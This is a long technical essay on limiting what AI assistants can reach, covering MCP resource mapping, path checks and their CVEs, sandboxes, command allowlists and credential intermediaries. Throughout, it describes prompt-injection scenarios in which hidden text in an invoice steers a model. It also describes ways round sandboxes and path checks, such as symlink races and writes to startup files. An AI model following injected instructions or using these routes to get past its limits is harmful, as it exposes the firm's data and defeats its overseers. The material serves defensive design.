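The type of interface depends on how the server uses the string. If the server looks the string up in a table of objects it can serve, the interface is mapped, even though the identifiers look like paths, and an unexpected string matches nothing. If the server appends the string to a directory name and asks the operating system for the file at that path, this is interface B, and an unexpected string may lead to a real file that nobody meant to offer. The published template could be either, but its description suggests interface B, which is also easier to program.

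An invoice scheme can also fail the test. A server might build a path by inserting whatever it receives between "/srv/finance/invoice-" and ".pdf". Unless it first checks that the value is a number, "invoice://{number}" is effectively a raw path. The maintainers' specific rule about sanitizing paths mentions only "file" resources, so only the general duty to validate would cover this server.

Two details of the protocol can expose data even when the mapping is careful. A server may return several items for one read, such as every file in a directory, so it has to check permission for each item as well as for the directory. Clients may also fetch "https" resources directly from the web, which bypasses the server's permission check, choice of fields and masking. Model Context Protocol recommends the "https" scheme only for resources that the client can load by itself, so it is the wrong choice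 for the firm's invoices.

### Lists that depend on the caller

The server could also limit what the assistant learns by listing fewer resources. For the task about Arden Paper, it would list 14 invoices instead of 300. MCP's July revision changed how a server may restrict the list.

Earlier revisions allowed a server to change its lists while a host was connected. Alexander's example is a database server whose tools "query" and "list_tables" appear only after the model has called "connect_database". The final text of 28 July forbids this for both tools and resources. A list may change over time, but it "MUST NOT vary per-connection or as a side effect of other requests". It may vary with the request's authorisation, since every request carries its own credentials. The database server now has to list "query" from the start and reject any call that lacks the identifier returned by "connect_database".

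Alexander wanted hosts to be able to reuse lists. If a main model starts 20 helper models and each might get a different list from each of 5 servers, the host has to fetch 100 lists. If the lists depend only on the server and the credentials, the host fetches 5 and gives every helper a copy.

Under this rule, the firm's server can't offer a "begin_task" tool that cuts the list to 14 invoices for the rest of the conversation. The firm can get the same result with a narrower credential. Before the model starts, the host obtains an access token (a temporary electronic pass) with a scope, or named permission, that covers only Arden Paper's invoices. The server checks the scope on each request, lists the 14 invoices and refuses to return any others. This takes more work than a "begin_task" tool but is more secure, because the same token governs both the list and the reads. Hiding an invoice from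 a list doesn't stop anyone from requesting it. Model Context Protocol also allows a tool's result to link to resources that appear in no list, so a server has to check every read anyway.

Tokens tend to accumulate permissions, however. When a request needs more permission than the token carries, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that the server's refusal indicate the required scopes, and the client can then ask for a wider token. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask. That spares the user from granting the same permission twice, but an assistant that needed contracts for one step can still read them ten steps later. The host therefore has to start each task with a new token.

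Separate tokens also reduce the saving Alexander wanted. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) forbids sharing a "private" list between different access tokens. Twenty helpers with a token each would need 100 fetches again, though helpers working on the same task could reasonably share a token.

If a server marks a filtered list "public" by mistake, a gateway may store the list it received for a director and give it to a buyer in purchasing, even though both logged in. The buyer would learn that invoice 418 exists, although a server that checks each read would still block the buyer from reading it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python library avoids this mistake by marking every result as private and immediately out of date unless the developer chooses otherwise.

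The rule applies to servers, so a host can still show the model a shorter list than the one it received. A firm can also run a separate copy of the server for each task, with the 14 invoices written into its configuration. The July revision of Model Context Protocol deprecated Roots, a feature that let a host tell a server which directories to work in. The protocol suggests replacing it with tool arguments, resource URIs or server configuration. These differ in security, because a model that writes the directory into a tool argument can write a different one next time, while a directory in the server's configuration stays fixed.

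The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers faced the same difficulty with the protocol's feature for long-running jobs. An earlier version of the feature had a method for listing jobs, but the maintainers removed it because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to limit the list to the right ones.

### AC4A: one permission for a tool and a web page

So far the assistant has reached invoices only through the firm's server. If it can also use a browser, it may find the same invoices on a page of the accounting software, where the server's checks don't apply. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that fine-grained access control suits agents that work through a browser or a whole screen. Sharma and Grossman (2026) attempt it in *AC4A* by attaching permissions to the resource itself, so that one permission covers access through both the server and the browser.

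In AC4A, an application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might divide into years, months and days, and a permission for a month covers all its days. Each permission combines a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create. "Year(2026)::Month(June), read" lets an agent see the events of June 2026 but not change them. A question mark stands for any value, so "Year(?)::Month(January), read" covers every January.

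When the agent calls a tool, a permission function written by the application's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts whatever the user's granted permissions cover and allows the call if nothing remains. For example, if the agent asks for events from June and July but the user has granted access only to June, July remains, so AC4A refuses the call and can show the user what is missing.

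For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions. On Outlook's calendar page, for example, the grid of events requires permission to read the month on display, and the "New event" button requires permission to create events. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places a dark box over each part that the agent lacks permission for.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A in two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. In the booking, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini used Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could find free dates that month, but AC4A blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June. It could search flights, but could book flight DL 1847 only after the user had granted create permission for that flight. The same permissions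 produced the same refusals in the browser. This establishes that the design works on real pages but provides little evidence of how well it works, because Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and give no rates for completed tasks, wrongful refusals or successful attacks.

AC4A relies completely on the mappings, and Sharma and Grossman consider this its main practical limitation. They wrote the Outlook configuration without Microsoft's help, so any redesign of the page could break it. Parts of a page that the configuration doesn't mention remain visible, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. This is convenient for logos and menus, but it would also expose a new panel showing next month's events.

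The paper's own sample permission function for a calendar shows how easily a mapping can go wrong. The function chooses the required permission based on words in the call's name. Names containing "create" or "add" need create permission, names containing "update" or "edit" need write permission, and all others need only read permission. A call named "delete_event" would therefore need only read permission.

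The check is sound only if the subtraction never drops part of the need that no permission covers. Sharma and Grossman write that the check remains sound as long as the subtraction never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is not enough, because a function that always returned an empty result would meet it and approve every request.

The format can't express some useful rules. For example, it can't allow purchases under $200 unless they are defined as a separate kind of resource. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent that received write permission to move one meeting can later delete another meeting on the same day. In AC4A's YOLO mode, a language model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. The AC4A paper describes this mode as insecure and suitable only for experiments or for cases where a log is enough.

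### What a mapped interface can still give away

Mapping removes one important part of the risk of giving a model access to files, which is that the model could write a path to something nobody meant to offer. Vendors sometimes present it as removing the whole risk, but data can still be leaked or misused in other ways, including through the mapping layer itself.

Names alone can disclose sensitive information. A list of all 300 invoices reveals every supplier, and a buyer may learn more from the name "Holt Insolvency Law" than from the amount on the invoice. Leaving the supplier out of the name would solve this, but the model would then have to open invoices to find the right ones. MCP servers can also autocomplete template values, which in effect provides a searchable list, so autocomplete needs the same permission check as the list.

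Error messages can also reveal file paths. The Model Context Protocol's sample error for a missing resource repeats only the URI that the caller sent, so the caller learns nothing new. But if a server passes on an operating system error such as "Permission denied: /srv/finance/invoice-418.pdf", the caller learns where the firm keeps its invoices and that this one exists. The server should record that message in its own log and return a general one.

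Permitted data may also reveal something about restricted data. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that is allowed to see this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event is marked "weekly", the agent can infer that it will also take place next week.

The mapping layer still needs wide permissions. To serve any of the 300 invoices, the server must be able to open all of them, so someone could trick it into misusing that access, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If it runs under an account that can read the whole share, a flaw in its lookup exposes 12,000 files, including payroll. The Agentic AI Foundation advises limiting a server's own credentials to what its tools need. The firm could move the invoices into their own directory and let the server's account read only that directory, so that the same flaw would expose 300 files. The lookup table also needs protection,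 since anyone who can edit it can point invoice 417 at another file. Even with these risks, the mapping layer is an improvement because the wide permissions now belong to a small program that the firm's staff can test.

Mapping doesn't make an object's contents trustworthy either. Invoice 417 may contain a hidden instruction whether the model retrieves it by number or by path. Sharma and Grossman accept that access control alone can't stop prompt injection, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue for combining access control with defences that separate instructions from data.

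The choice of fields helps more here than the identifier does. An amount, a date and a status of "paid" or "unpaid" cannot contain an instruction if the server checks that each value has the right form. The supplier's name could contain one, so the server should take it from the firm's own register instead of the document. The supplier's message is the most dangerous field, and the reply for invoice 417 omits it. But if the employee asks why Arden Paper disputes a payment, the answer is probably in that message, and the server then has to pass the supplier's own words to the model.

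## Allowlists of paths and commands

Many assistants can't work through mapped objects alone. A programming assistant has to open whatever source file a bug leads to, and registering each file as an object first would be tedious. Its developers therefore let it write paths and commands, which they check against a list. The list can be an allowlist, which permits only its entries, or a denylist, which blocks only its entries.

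An outdated denylist gives the assistant too much access, while an outdated allowlist gives it too little. Suppose the firm denies its assistant one directory, /srv/finance-payroll, and a year later the personnel office starts keeping bonuses in /srv/finance-bonuses. The assistant can read the bonuses until someone adds the new directory to the list. If the firm instead allows only /srv/finance, and the accounts office moves new invoices to /srv/invoices-2027, the assistant can't read invoices it needs. Refusing a request that the task needs is called a false denial.

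Denylists are also weak because one file can have several names, so a rule against a path has to catch every way of writing it. An allowlist check refuses any spelling it doesn't recognise.

Saltzer and Schroeder preferred allowlists because users complain when they are wrongly refused access. Users of an AI assistant may not complain, because the assistant may skip the files it couldn't open and return an incomplete list. When someone does complain, the quickest fix is to add a broader entry, such as /srv, but an overly broad entry is as hard to notice as a gap in a denylist. The code that checks requests against the list can also allow requests it should refuse.

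### Checking a path

Interface B in the invoice example accepts any path inside /srv/finance. To enforce that limit, the server has to work out which file the path leads to, check that the file is inside that directory, and open the same file it checked.

The text of a path may not show where it leads. Two dots (..) mean "go up one directory", and a symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path. The canonical path is the real location of a file after the system has resolved these steps. Anthropic warns that the server must resolve links before it validates the path, because a link inside an allowed folder can point outside it. The server should resolve the allowed directory too. If /srv is a link to /data/srv, every invoice has a canonical path starting with /data/srv, and the server would refuse them all if it compared those paths with the unresolved text "/srv/finance". A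 new file has no canonical path yet, so the server resolves the directory that will contain it.

The server then compares the canonical path with the allowed directory. Comparing the two as text is tempting and wrong:

| Path the model writes | Canonical path | Canonical path starts with the text "/srv/finance" | File is inside /srv/finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| /srv/finance/invoice-417.pdf | /srv/finance/invoice-417.pdf | yes | yes |
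| /srv/finance/latest.pdf, a link | /srv/finance/invoice-417.pdf | yes | yes |
| /srv/finance/../legal/lease.pdf | /srv/legal/lease.pdf | no | no |
| /srv/finance-payroll/may.csv | /srv/finance-payroll/may.csv | yes | no |

If the allowed directory is "/srv/finance", a check that only compares the starting text also lets through paths in "/srv/finance-payroll". The server should compare whole components, the names between the slashes, because "finance" and "finance-payroll" are different names. Adding a slash to the allowed directory before comparing the text has the same effect, because the payroll paths don't start with "/srv/finance/".

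After a path is checked but before the file is opened, someone who can write to the directory might replace the file with a link to another one. The Go Blog, written by the developers of the Go language, warns that resolving links and then validating the result is open to this kind of race.

The remedy is to have the operating system check and open the file in one operation. The program opens the allowed directory once and then opens files relative to it. According to a proposal for Go, the usual Unix call for this, openat, still follows absolute paths and links that lead out of the directory. Linux has a stricter call, openat2, whose RESOLVE_BENEATH flag refuses them. Go 1.24 added a similar facility, os.Root. Once the file is open, the program should use its file descriptor for everything else. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that the descriptor keeps referring to the same file even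 if someone changes the path.

Anthropic's Python library for Claude had a flaw of this kind in 2026. Its memory tool lets a model keep notes in one directory. According to *CVE-2026-34452*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, one version of the tool checked that a path resolved inside the directory, but then used the unresolved path to read and write. Anyone able to write to the directory could redirect a link after the check and before the file was used. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.87.0. Using the resolved path would have reduced the risk but not removed it, because someone could still replace a directory along that path.

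This danger is small if only the accounts office can write to /srv/finance, but larger if the assistant can run commands in the directory it reads from, because those commands can create links.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server gives a model tools to read, write and list files. Whoever starts the server names the allowed directories in its startup arguments, and the server must check every path against them. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security firm Cymulate, describes two ways that check failed in 2025.

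CVE-2025-53110 resulted from the text comparison described above. The server accepted any path that started with the name of an allowed directory, so a server limited to /srv/finance would also have served files from /srv/finance-payroll, a separate directory. Comparing whole path components prevents this error.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, concerned symbolic links. The server resolved each link and raised an error if it led outside the allowed directories. But resolving a path also fails when a file is new and doesn't exist yet, so the code treated any error as a sign of a new file and checked the parent directory instead. When a link led outside the allowed directories, the code therefore caught that error too, found that the directory containing the link was allowed, and approved the request. A sound version checks the parent directory only when the error means that the file doesn't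 exist, and refuses the request on any other error.

The link flaw was more serious because it exposed any file that the server's account could reach, whereas the text comparison exposed only directories with similar names. Beber also showed that writing outside the allowed directory could lead to running code, since some files start programs when a user logs in. In one of his tests, Claude opened a directory that was not on the server's list, and only afterward noticed this and remarked that it might be a security flaw.

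The published severity scores don't reflect the difference between the flaws. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), in a database of open-source software flaws, rates the text-comparison flaw 7.3, or "high". NVD's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists GitHub's score for the link flaw, also 7.3, and adds none of its own. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rate both flaws 9.6, or "critical". The gap is probably due in part to GitHub using version 4.0 of the scoring system and GitLab using version 3.1. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* rates the link flaw 8.4 and credits that score partly to NVD, whose page shows 7.3.

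The sources also differ on which older release contains the fixes. NVD and OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) name 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01, while Beber and GitLab describe versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected. All of them list 2025.7.1 as fixed. Anthropic released that version on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber reported the flaws.

Nine months later, the same text comparison appeared in another Anthropic product. OSV's *CVE-2026-34451* (2026) describes a memory tool in the company's TypeScript library that compared paths without adding the final slash. A model misled by prompt injection could read and write in a neighbouring directory whose name started with the allowed directory's name. The flaw scored 6.3 for severity, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.81.0. The mistake probably recurs because the faulty check passes ordinary tests, which rarely include a neighbouring directory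 with a similar name.

### MCP Roots

MCP's Roots feature, part of the protocol since November 2024, let a client give a server a list of directories to use, usually the folders the user had opened. The server requested the list with "roots/list" and could request it again after the client reported a change.

Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2024) stated that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate", but only recommended that servers respect them. The protocol maintainers' guide to client features explains that this is because servers run code the client can't control. It presents roots as a way to prevent accidents with trusted servers, and leaves actual security to file permissions and sandboxes. A developer who read only the 2024 definition could easily have mistaken roots for a barrier. *Roots* (2026) is clearer, describing them as "informational guidance rather than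 an access-control mechanism".

That page also marks the feature as deprecated, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. Van Gent (2026) proposed the deprecation in April in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577). He argued that few clients and servers used Roots, that a boundary servers could ignore was of limited use, and that tool parameters, resource URIs, server configuration and environment variables gave developers more explicit alternatives. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the maintainers may remove Roots in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

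Van Gent also claims that the change has a "net positive" effect on security, because Roots gives servers information about the user's file system that could help a malicious server look for files outside the intended directories. The change does improve security, but only slightly. A server running on the user's machine under her account can usually list her folders without Roots, and a server that needs a directory's path to do its work gets the same information from a tool parameter.

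The proposal doesn't discuss who writes the path. With Roots, the host could take the list from the folder the user had opened, and the model had no part in it. An honest server could then compare each path the model requested with a list the model hadn't written. With a tool parameter, the model may write the directory along with everything else:

```json
{
  "name": "search_files",
  "arguments": {
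    "directory": "/srv/finance",
    "text": "Arden Paper"
  }
}
```

A hidden instruction in an invoice can make the model change the directory it passes to the server as easily as the search text. If the server uses that directory as its boundary, the model is setting its own limits, so the check doesn't restrict its access.

The other replacements are safer. Resource URIs work well if the server looks them up in a table of permitted objects. Server configuration is safer still if the model can't edit the configuration file, but a fixed directory doesn't change when the user opens another project. The main convenience of Roots was that the directory did change, and a host can keep this convenience by rejecting any call whose directory lies outside the folders the user has opened, or by filling in the directory itself after the model writes the rest of the call.

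Van Gent writes that deprecating Roots raises no new security concerns. This is true of the deprecation itself, because existing software keeps working as before, but not of a server whose developer replaces Roots with only a tool parameter. The Filesystem server, which MCP's guide cites as a complete example of respecting roots, can avoid the problem by relying on the directories in its startup arguments.

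### Enforcement by the operating system

A path check inside a tool covers only the requests that pass through that tool. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains why this isn't enough for assistants that run code. The host can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see or control any programs the command then starts. A sandbox enforced by the operating system covers those programs too.

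One kind of sandbox leaves the ordinary file system in place and has the operating system block certain operations. Claude Code's sandbox works this way, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Under Anthropic's rules, programs in the sandbox can read files but can write only inside the user's workspace, and by default they cannot make network connections.

Under those rules, programs can still read secrets elsewhere on the machine, such as the cloud credentials in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, so the network block would be the only defense against theft.

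Another kind of sandbox gives the assistant a separate file system containing only the folders it needs. Claude Cowork runs the assistant's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic mounts the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder there, meaning that both appear inside the virtual machine, while the user's other files do not. Cowork offers three modes for mounted folders:

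| Mount mode | Read files | Create and change files | Delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | yes | no | no |
| Read-write | yes | yes | yes |
| Read-write without deletion | yes | yes | no |

Read-only access is enough for an assistant that lists unpaid invoices, although a misled assistant could still put what it reads into its reply. Read-write access without deletion suits an assistant that drafts documents in a shared folder, where it might otherwise delete other people's work by mistake. This restriction protects less well against deliberate damage than against mistakes, because a program that is allowed to change a file can usually erase its contents.

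Mounting also limits the harm from mistakes in a path check. If the firm ran its server in a sandbox with only /srv/finance mounted, a faulty text comparison would still approve requests for /srv/finance-payroll, but the server would find no such directory. The firm could restrict access further by copying the 14 invoices into an empty folder and mounting only that folder, read-only. The assistant could then reach no other invoice, even with a shell. As with interface D, the program would have to select the right 14 files.

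However, the operating system can't replace the server's own checks, because if buyers and directors use the same server, only the server can identify who made a request.

A sandbox also protects only against programs that run inside it. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were harder to audit there and some had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. A file server installed this way is not restricted to the mounted folder, so its own path check matters again. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to run each command in the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive hidden instruction or a careless approval could cause a command to run outside it.

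Cowork administrators can also set an allowlist of folders users may mount. This path check needs the same care with links. Anthropic found that established sandboxing software held up in its products while custom code around it failed. The flaws in Anthropic's file server and memory tools fit that pattern, which is a good reason to use the operating system's own facilities for opening files instead of writing another path comparison.

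### Allowlists of commands

Developers often try to restrict which commands an assistant with a shell may run. An allowlist of commands gives much weaker protection than an allowlist of paths, because a canonical path identifies one file or directory, while a command's name identifies a program whose behavior depends on its arguments, its settings and the files it reads.

Suppose the firm allows its assistant to run only "cat", a Unix program that prints the contents of files. The assistant can still use "cat" to print any file the account may read, including the payroll. To prevent that, the firm has to check the arguments as well, using the path check described earlier. This is harder in a shell, which expands variables and wildcards before it starts the program, so the program may receive different text from what the host checked. The host can avoid this problem by starting the program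 directly with a fixed list of arguments, which in effect makes it a narrow tool.

Some programs can change files or start other programs. Anthropic gives the example of "find", which searches for files but can also run a deletion command on each result. NVIDIA's Red Team reports that attackers commonly use an approved tool to call a restricted one. A host that checks only the first word of a command will miss such calls.

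Denylists work less well than allowlists. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues that a coding assistant "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". He accepts a short denylist as a first step for a new team but recommends an allowlist for any assistant with a terminal. His sample policy permits the project's build, test and formatting tools, read-only commands for the version-control system Git, and edits to files inside one repository, the folder holding the project's code. Anything else requires approval.

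Even this careful list permits almost any action on the files within reach. An assistant that may edit files and run the project's tests can put any code in a test and run it. Because the test command is on the list, the host detects nothing unusual. Removing the command would prevent this, but a programming assistant that can't run tests is much less useful. NVIDIA makes the same point about test-driven development, which requires an assistant to write code and run it to see the result.

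Thakker's policy depends less on its list of commands than on its other rules, which confine the assistant to one repository in a disposable environment, keep credentials out of that environment and forbid the assistant to change its own policy. He also says that several of the rules should be enforced independently of the command policy. For example, version control should protect important branches of the code and a firewall should restrict the network, so that these limits remain if the assistant gets around the policy.

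NVIDIA goes further and considers command lists redundant where the operating system enforces the right limits, though it says they may help if the sandbox is badly set up. Even if the lists don't stop an attacker, they let a host run routine commands without interrupting the user and ask about the rest, which may catch a model's mistakes. But the sandbox still has to be strict enough to handle a listed command that does something unexpected.

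### NVIDIA's file controls

NVIDIA's Red Team divides its controls into those it considers mandatory and those it recommends. Apart from network limits, the mandatory ones concern writing files:

| File control | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block writing outside the workspace | mandatory | some files run automatically or redirect other programs |
| Block writing to configuration files, wherever they are | mandatory | these files can start programs outside the sandbox |
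| Block reading outside the workspace | recommended | reading helps an attacker explore the machine and find secrets |

Writing to a file outside the workspace can be dangerous even if the file contains only text. A shell runs the commands in its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal, so an assistant that can write to that file can run code later, outside its sandbox. Changing Git's settings could send data to an attacker's server. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system block such writes, and that company policy forbid the most sensitive ones even if the user approves them.

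Configuration files need separate treatment because many lie inside the workspace, where the assistant may otherwise write freely. They include settings that run a command when an event occurs, startup commands for local MCP servers, and instruction files that an assistant reads at the start of each task. A harmful change can spread through a shared repository to everyone who copies it. Under NVIDIA's rule, only the user may change these files, by hand, and the assistant's software should offer no way to approve a change. This is inconvenient for users, who often want an assistant to help write its own settings. The same rule would protect a fixed directory list in an MCP server's configuration.

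The team also recommends putting the whole programming environment in the sandbox, including any MCP servers it starts, and running these programs under their own user account where possible. Anthropic instead runs local MCP servers outside Cowork's virtual machine. This lets them work with local databases and similar programs, but each server then needs its own limits.

NVIDIA combines its file rules in four tiers:

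1. A company-wide denylist protects critical files outside the workspace, and neither users nor their allowlists can override it.
2. The assistant may read and write inside the workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. An allowlist permits particular operations elsewhere, such as reading one key that the assistant needs to reach a code server.
4. The system refuses everything else unless the user approves that particular case.

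The denylist limits what people can allow. The fourth tier already refuses anything nobody has allowed, but a tired user might approve a write to her shell's startup file, or a team might add her whole home directory to its allowlist after repeated complaints. In either case, the denylist would still block writes to that file. NVIDIA also requires a fresh approval each time an action would break the sandbox's limits, so that one hasty decision doesn't become a standing permission.

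The fourth tier refuses reads outside the workspace by default, so the tiers restrict reading more than the table suggests. This refusal should be mandatory for the firm's assistant. NVIDIA wrote its guidance for programming assistants, where the worst outcome is usually an attacker running code on a developer's machine. An assistant that answers questions about invoices and can write to suppliers may never need to run code, but it could do serious harm just by reading the payroll.

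## Network services reached through an intermediary

Suppose the firm moves its 12,000 files to an online document service, which gives each invoice an address such as "/invoices/417". The firm's file permissions and sandboxes no longer protect the invoices, because another company now stores them. The service checks the credential in each request, usually a key or a token, to determine what the caller may do.

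An assistant that can read a key stored in its settings can also leak it. Anthropic's engineers point out that if a credential never enters the sandbox, no user, attacker or model can steal it from there. The firm can keep credentials out of the sandbox by using an intermediary, a proxy or gateway that receives the assistant's requests, checks them and adds the credential itself.

### One request, step by step

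When the assistant asks for invoice 417, the host sends the intermediary a request like this:

```
GET /invoices/417
Host: documents.example
Proxy-Authorization: (session token)
```

The session token only identifies the calling session to the intermediary and would not open the document service. The host adds the token, so the model never has to see it. A thief who copied the token could use it only at the intermediary, which would still apply its checks.

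The intermediary looks up the session token in its own records to identify the agent and the user, here the invoice assistant working for a buyer in purchasing. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a particular request.

Next, the intermediary checks the operation and its arguments. "GET" means the request is to read something, and the rest of the line identifies what to read. A rule that lets the invoice assistant read invoices would allow this request and refuse "DELETE /invoices/417", although both go to the same host. Whoever maintains such a rule has to know how the service structures its addresses and update the rule when they change.

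Like a file path, a network destination can change after the check. Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that a domain name may resolve to a harmless machine when a program checks it and to one inside the firm's network when the program connects. An approved URL may also redirect to a forbidden one. The intermediary should therefore connect to the IP address it checked and check every redirect as a new request.

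If the request passes, the intermediary obtains a credential for the service and forwards the request:

```
GET /invoices/417
Host: documents.example
Authorization: (token for documents.example, valid for five minutes)
```

In his Help Net Security interview, Thakker treats credential lifetime and the use of an intermediary as separate decisions, though people often merge them. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential is useful, while an intermediary determines whether the agent can leak it at all. He recommends using both, and adds that when a service accepts only permanent keys, an intermediary is the only way to keep the key away from the agent.

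The service's reply passes back through the intermediary, which can remove fields, as the mapping layer did for invoice 417. It should also remove any new token or login cookie, or the assistant will end up holding a credential. It can also check the reply for hidden instructions. Anthropic prefers to do this before the model reads the reply, despite the delay, because if a poisoned reply leads the model to send data out, the logs will show only a successful, authorised call. A small, fast model can do the inspection, though Anthropic concedes that it will miss some attacks.

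This arrangement is easy to undo by accident. Thakker warns that keeping a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. Refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new short-lived ones, are also commonly left within the agent's reach. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's July revision documents how clients can request refresh tokens, because an agent's task may run for a long time. If the agent can read the refresh token, the five-minute limit on the short-lived token achieves very little, so the intermediary should keep the refresh token.

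### OAuth scopes

Many services issue their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. She approves the access on a page run by an authorization server, which then issues the program an access token. The token carries one or more scopes, the named permissions she has approved.

A document service might offer a scope called "files:read", which the approval page describes as "read files". This sounds modest, and it does prevent the assistant from changing anything, but it says nothing about which files:

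| Scope | Files it covers | Files beyond the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| files:read | 12,000 | 11,986 |
| invoices:read | 300 | 286 |
| invoices:read:arden-paper | 14 | 0 |

With "files:read", the assistant can read the firm's contracts and every competing supplier's prices while it looks for Arden Paper's unpaid invoices. The last scope in the table would fit the task, but the service probably doesn't offer it. Developers usually define one list of scopes for all their customers, and they don't know who each customer's suppliers are. A firm with 80 suppliers would need 160 scopes just to separate reading from approving for each one.

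The Model Context Protocol's guidance advises against catch-all scopes such as "files:*". A thief who steals a token with such a scope can use it for unrelated tasks, and revoking the token interrupts everything else that depends on it. Logs are also less useful when one scope covers every operation. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting others when an operation first needs them.

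Model Context Protocol's default can work against this advice. If a server doesn't indicate which scopes a request needs, clients are supposed to request every scope the server has published. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't judge individual scopes, whereas the user and the authorization server can narrow the request on the approval page. That works if the server publishes only a minimal list. If it publishes everything, the user has to narrow the request, and someone who approves most prompts out of habit probably won't read a long list of scopes closely.

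The intermediary can make finer distinctions than scopes do. It can hold a token for "invoices:read" and still refuse any invoice that isn't from Arden Paper. A request for "/invoices/417" doesn't name the supplier, so the intermediary must either check the number against a list of the 14 permitted invoices or read the supplier's name in the reply and discard the reply if the name is wrong. The second method is simpler to set up, but it doesn't suit operations that change something, because the service has already made the change by the time the reply arrives.

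### What both the agent and the user may do

The firm must also decide whether the assistant uses its own permissions or those of the person it is working for. If it uses its own, a buyer can use it to read an invoice reserved for directors. If it uses the buyer's login, it can do everything she can, and the logs don't show which of them acted.

Thakker's answer depends on whom the agent works for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it gets its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that works for one person also gets its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too, and the agent may do only "what both are allowed to do".

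For the invoice assistant and a buyer who can approve small invoices, the rule works like this:

| Request | Assistant may | Buyer may | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 417 | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read invoice 418, for directors only | yes | no | refused |
| Approve invoice 417 | no | yes | refused |
| Read a payroll file | no | no | refused |

The restriction in the second row stops the buyer from using the assistant's wider access. The one in the third row stops the assistant from misusing the buyer's access, whether on its own or because a supplier has misled it with hidden text. Surapani and colleagues describe the same two-way limit between a user and the organisation that runs the agent, because a user may request something the organisation forbids, and the organisation may offer tools that a particular user is not allowed to use.

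Allowing only what both the user and the assistant may do also improves on giving the assistant all the user's permissions. That approach failed when the employee who received the poisoned invoice worked in payroll. Under this rule, the intermediary refuses the invoice assistant's request for salary data because the assistant may not read it, even though the employee may. The improvement disappears if the firm uses one general assistant for every department, because that assistant needs access to payroll files and can then do whatever the employee may do. The rule is much more effective with separate assistants that have narrow permissions.

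Even then, the intersection can allow more than the task needs. The assistant and the buyer are both allowed to read the invoices of Arden Paper's competitors, so the rule allows a request for one of those invoices, whatever prompted it. To prevent that, the firm has to include a third set in the intersection, the permissions for this task.

Anthropic's engineers consider it unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and they expect the answer to be a mixture. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for each session. The user can cancel that token without affecting her login.

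### Forwarding the caller's token

The intersection rule works only if the user's identity reaches the program that makes the check. Suppose the document service records which employees may read which invoices. The assistant's MCP server receives a token that identifies the buyer, and forwarding that token is the easiest way to tell the service who is asking.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token whose audience (the service it was issued for) is not that server. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's own authorization server instead of forwarding the one it received.

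Model Context Protocol's guidance gives several reasons for the ban on forwarding tokens. Forwarding works only if more than one service accepts the same token, so an attacker who breaks into one can use its callers' tokens at the others. The receiving service may wrongly assume that the server has validated the token. A client whose token works at both the server and the service can also avoid the server's limits and checks by calling the service directly. Thakker points out that an attacker could steal a forwarded token from any program it passes through.

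Developers have complained that the ban leaves them without a good alternative. peteski22 (2025), in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, argues that no standard existed for passing a user's identity on to the service behind an MCP server. The blog post cites the official Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers, which each take one fixed credential at startup. This works on one person's computer, where the credential can be her own, but a server shared by forty employees would need forty running copies or one credential that makes all forty look the same. Documentation from Apollo GraphQL, which makes software for connecting to business data, adds that many firms' existing services use the caller's original token to decide which customer's data to return. It also warns that forwarding the token can create a confused deputy.

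The three options differ in what the document service learns and in what a thief could take from the server:

| What the server sends | Can the service tell employees apart? | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's token, forwarded | yes | her access to every service that accepts the token |
| One fixed credential for everyone | no | everything the server may do, for as long as the credential lasts |
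| A separate token for this employee and service | yes | her access to one service, until the token expires |

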